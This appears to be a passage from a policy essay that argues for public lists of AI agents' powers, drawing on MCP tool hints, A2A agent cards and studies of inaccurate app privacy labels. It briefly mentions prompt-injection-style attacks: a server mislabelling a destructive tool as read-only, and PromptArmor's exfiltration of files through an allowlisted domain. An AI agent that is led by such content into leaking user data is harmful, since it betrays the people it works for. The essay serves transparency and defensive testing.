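Two widely known technical standards already require some description of what an agent can do, though neither was meant to inform the public. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An AI product that connects to an MCP server can request a list of the server's tools. According to the protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a description and the inputs the tool accepts. Mailhand's new tool might appear as "send_mail", with a recipient, a subject and a message as inputs.

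An entry can also include four optional hints about whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with the outside world. If a developer leaves the hints out, other software should assume that the tool can make destructive changes and reach outside systems.

The hints are only as reliable as the developer who writes them. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) warned in March that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, had asked during the original design how software could use a flag it couldn't trust. The maintainers chose to treat all hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and recommended network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee.

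A hint about one tool also can't show what happens when an agent combines that tool with others. In March, five proposals for new hints or related features were open, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. At the time, no MCP product showed users the existing hints when asking for approval.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different companies give each other tasks. Each agent has an "agent card", a file that other software can read. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the card's fields, including the agent's name, version, skills and login requirements. A card for Mailhand could list "answers routine email" as a skill without mentioning that the agent remembers contacts for 90 days.

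This omission is deliberate, because the A2A Protocol is meant to let agents work together without access to each other's memory or tools. That is sensible for companies that want to cooperate without revealing how their products work, but it makes the card a poor guide to what an agent can access.

| Information | AgentRiskBOM record | MCP tool entry | A2A agent card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tools | Yes | Yes | No, only broader skills |
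| Whether a tool can write | Yes | Optional hint | No |
| Credentials the agent holds | Yes | No | No, only what callers need to use the agent |
| Memory | Yes | No | No |
| Approval rules | Yes | No | No |
| Logs | Yes | No | No |
| Main reader | Security reviewers | The connected AI product | Other agents |

### App permissions and privacy labels

Smartphones offer the closest precedent, because they have both permissions and privacy labels. The operating system enforces permissions, so if a user refuses an app access to their contacts, the app can't read them. Privacy labels are developers' declarations in the app store about what data an app collects and why. Apple introduced them in December 2020 and Google in 2022. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that Apple has said it doesn't verify its labels.

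Researchers can test a label by running the app and recording what it sends over the network. Xiao and colleagues did this for iOS apps, as did *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), which focused on tracking. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) describes another iOS study. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues) tested Android apps, and *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset.

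| Study | Apps tested | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| *Goodbye Tracking?* | 1,759 for iOS | Of the apps that claimed to collect no data, 68.6% contacted a known tracking company's domain when first opened |
| iOS study described in *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* | 1,687 for iOS | 16% sent data they hadn't declared |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 for iOS | 67% had labels that didn't match their behaviour |
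| Arkalakis and colleagues | Almost 5,000 for Android | 81% misrepresented what they collected or shared |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 for Vision Pro | 58% had an error in a label, privacy policy or machine-readable declaration |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Xiao and colleagues selected apps partly because they handled sensitive data or because their labels conflicted with their privacy policies, so 67% is probably too high for the App Store as a whole. Xiong and colleagues checked three kinds of document, which gave each app more chances to fail. But even in the study with the lowest percentage, about one app in six sent undeclared data.

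*PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison closer to listing an agent's powers, because it covered what apps could access as well as what they sent. It searched the code of popular Android games for possible access to sensitive data, such as location. The games' labels disclosed only 36.4% of what the search found, while their privacy policies disclosed 66.8%. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Bello and colleagues, 2026) compared labels with policies for 6,051 Android apps and found at least one inconsistency in over 90% of them. An inconsistency means that at least one of the two documents is wrong or incomplete, but the comparison doesn't show which.

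Developers can also declare too much. In *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, a study of 1.1 million Android apps, Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues found both over-reporting and under-reporting. A cautious agent maker might similarly declare every power its product could conceivably have, which would make the list legally accurate but useless for choosing between products.

Many of the errors came from code that developers had taken from other companies. Xiao and colleagues found that an analytics package called Flurry collected precise locations from 76 apps, although its instructions for filling in the label didn't include declaring location. Of the 18 such guides they examined, 14 were wrong, incomplete or vague. Agent makers have a similar problem with plugins and outside MCP servers. OpenAI should know what its own browser tool can do, but it may know less about each of the more than 1,000 plugins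 in ChatGPT's directory. Arkalakis and colleagues traced discrepancies to the app's own code in 41% of cases, however, so developers can't blame outside code for every error.

A machine-readable format won't make declarations accurate either. Of the 84 Vision Pro apps that included Apple's machine-readable privacy file, 41 had errors in it. The developers of 23 of those 41 apps declared in the file that the app didn't track users, but the app sent data to known tracking domains.

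The access limits that Apple enforces were much more reliable. Its headset processes eye and hand movements itself and generally doesn't pass the raw data to apps. Xiong and colleagues found no raw sensor data in the undisclosed traffic, though they ran each app for only 20 minutes. For agents, this suggests generating as much of the list as possible from the settings that control access, such as token permissions and network rules. If Mailhand's token doesn't allow sending, the entry "cannot send mail" stays true even if an attacker tricks the model.

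### Grading claims by their evidence

Because self-declared lists are often wrong, readers need to know how strong the evidence for each entry is. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way to record this. It rates one release of an agent from 0 to 3 on each of 40 capabilities, such as whether the agent waits for approval before actions with real consequences. A separate grade shows whether the evidence is only documentation, or also includes code, test runs or independent testing. Fixed rules turn the results into an overall level from zero to seven "stripes".

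Naik and colleagues tried this on 30 public agent projects, using only code and documentation. A project can't get more than two stripes under their rules unless test runs demonstrate the main safety behaviours, so two was the maximum here. Seventeen projects got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 got no definite level because the language models that did the rating hadn't seen the necessary files.

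The levels weren't very stable. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence was selected differently. Naik and colleagues say nobody should use the levels for certification or public rankings.

The evidence grades could be useful without the overall level. Mailhand's record could list the approval rule as supported by the company's own tests, and the 90-day limit on memory as supported only by its documentation. If OpenAI had labelled the isolation of ChatGPT's code environment as "stated by the developer, not independently tested", people might have been more careful about uploading medical records.

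### Objections to publication

A public list would help attackers somewhat. Someone who reads that Mailhand can write to old contacts without approval knows that it is worth breaking into a contact's account. But an attacker can usually learn this by subscribing and experimenting, which most customers won't do. Exact filter rules and allowlists are more sensitive, and a company could reasonably keep some of them out of the public version. But this can leave out information that matters. PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork sent files out through a domain on the allowlist, so an entry that said only "approved sites" would have hidden the important detail.

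Companies may also fear revealing trade secrets, but AgentRiskBOM doesn't require them to publish their prompts. It uses a hash instead, a short code computed from the text (the "fingerprint" in Mailhand's record). The hash changes whenever the text does, so outsiders can see that a company has edited its prompts but can't read them. A list could also omit features that aren't yet available. Competitors would still learn which tools a product has, but they can already learn that by buying it.

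The objection that products change every week is a good argument against writing the list by hand, but a much weaker one against generating it with software. Developers of phone apps have the same problem, and *Which Code Statements Implement Privacy Behaviors in Android Applications?* (2025) suggests generators that automatically update an app's label when its code changes. Agent makers could regenerate their lists in a similar way each time they release a new tool or change a default. They would also have to state the plan, region and date, because two customers may have different access on the same day.

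Finally, most users may never read the list. Research summarised in *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* found that most users didn't know iOS labels existed, and one study concluded that the labels hadn't changed what apps did with data. But *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites evidence that demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive data, so a label can influence some choices even if most people ignore it.

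A list can also protect people who never read it. An administrator may read it before approving an agent for 5,000 employees, and researchers can check whether the product matches it. The studies of phone apps found so many false labels because Apple and Google had required developers to publish claims specific enough to check.

### Tiered access, change logs and protected testing

One compromise is to publish a summary and give the full record to regulators and vetted researchers. Mailhand's summary could cover its ability to send mail and when it asks first, while the full record would also include the filter rules and technical settings. A2A already supports a basic version of this by letting an agent offer an extended card to callers who have logged in. The EU's Digital Services Act also lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks.

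The public summary would have to include every type of access that matters to users. Otherwise, this option would be little better than the confidential filings under the EU's AI Act. Researchers would also need permission to report publicly that a company's record is wrong, even if they can't publish the record itself.

Companies could also publish an automatic change log. MCP already supports part of this, because a server that supports the feature should notify connected software when its list of tools changes. That notice goes to the AI product, which doesn't have to show it to the user. A public log would add a dated entry such as "Mailhand can now send mail without approval to existing contacts", and would keep the old entries. Customers could subscribe to changes instead of rereading a help page, and a regulator could see what a company had said on a given day. The log would be most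 reliable if the system that turns a feature on also wrote the entry, because nobody would have to remember to do it.

Lists and logs will still contain errors, so people outside the company need to be able to test them safely. Xiong and colleagues had to build their own tools to test Vision Pro apps because the headset has no interface for automated testing. They made a Bluetooth device that posed as a mouse and keyboard, along with equipment to press the headset's physical buttons. They reported their results to Apple, which reproduced them. They also contacted the developers of 119 apps. Ten replied. Two of them agreed to improve their disclosures, and four disputed some of the findings.

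Researchers who test agents can face legal trouble. A realistic test may involve building a malicious web page and trying to make an agent leak data, which a company could treat as a breach of its terms. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit to a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they test in good faith and follow disclosure rules.

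Such a promise should cover false declarations as well as security flaws. A researcher who discovers that Mailhand keeps notes for a year instead of 90 days may not have found a way to attack it, so the company's security reporting programme might not apply. A company could reasonably require researchers to use their own accounts and data and to report privately first, but it shouldn't be able to delay publication indefinitely. Perplexity disabled Comet's local interface only after SquareX went public.

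Legal protection alone won't be enough for agents that run on a company's servers. Xiong and colleagues could record what the apps sent because the headset was in their laboratory. Someone testing ChatGPT Work can see requests that reach their own server but not connections to anyone else's. OpenAI could let users download a list of every outside address their session contacted, with the time and amount of data sent. Testers could check part of that list by having the agent contact servers they control and seeing whether those connections appear.
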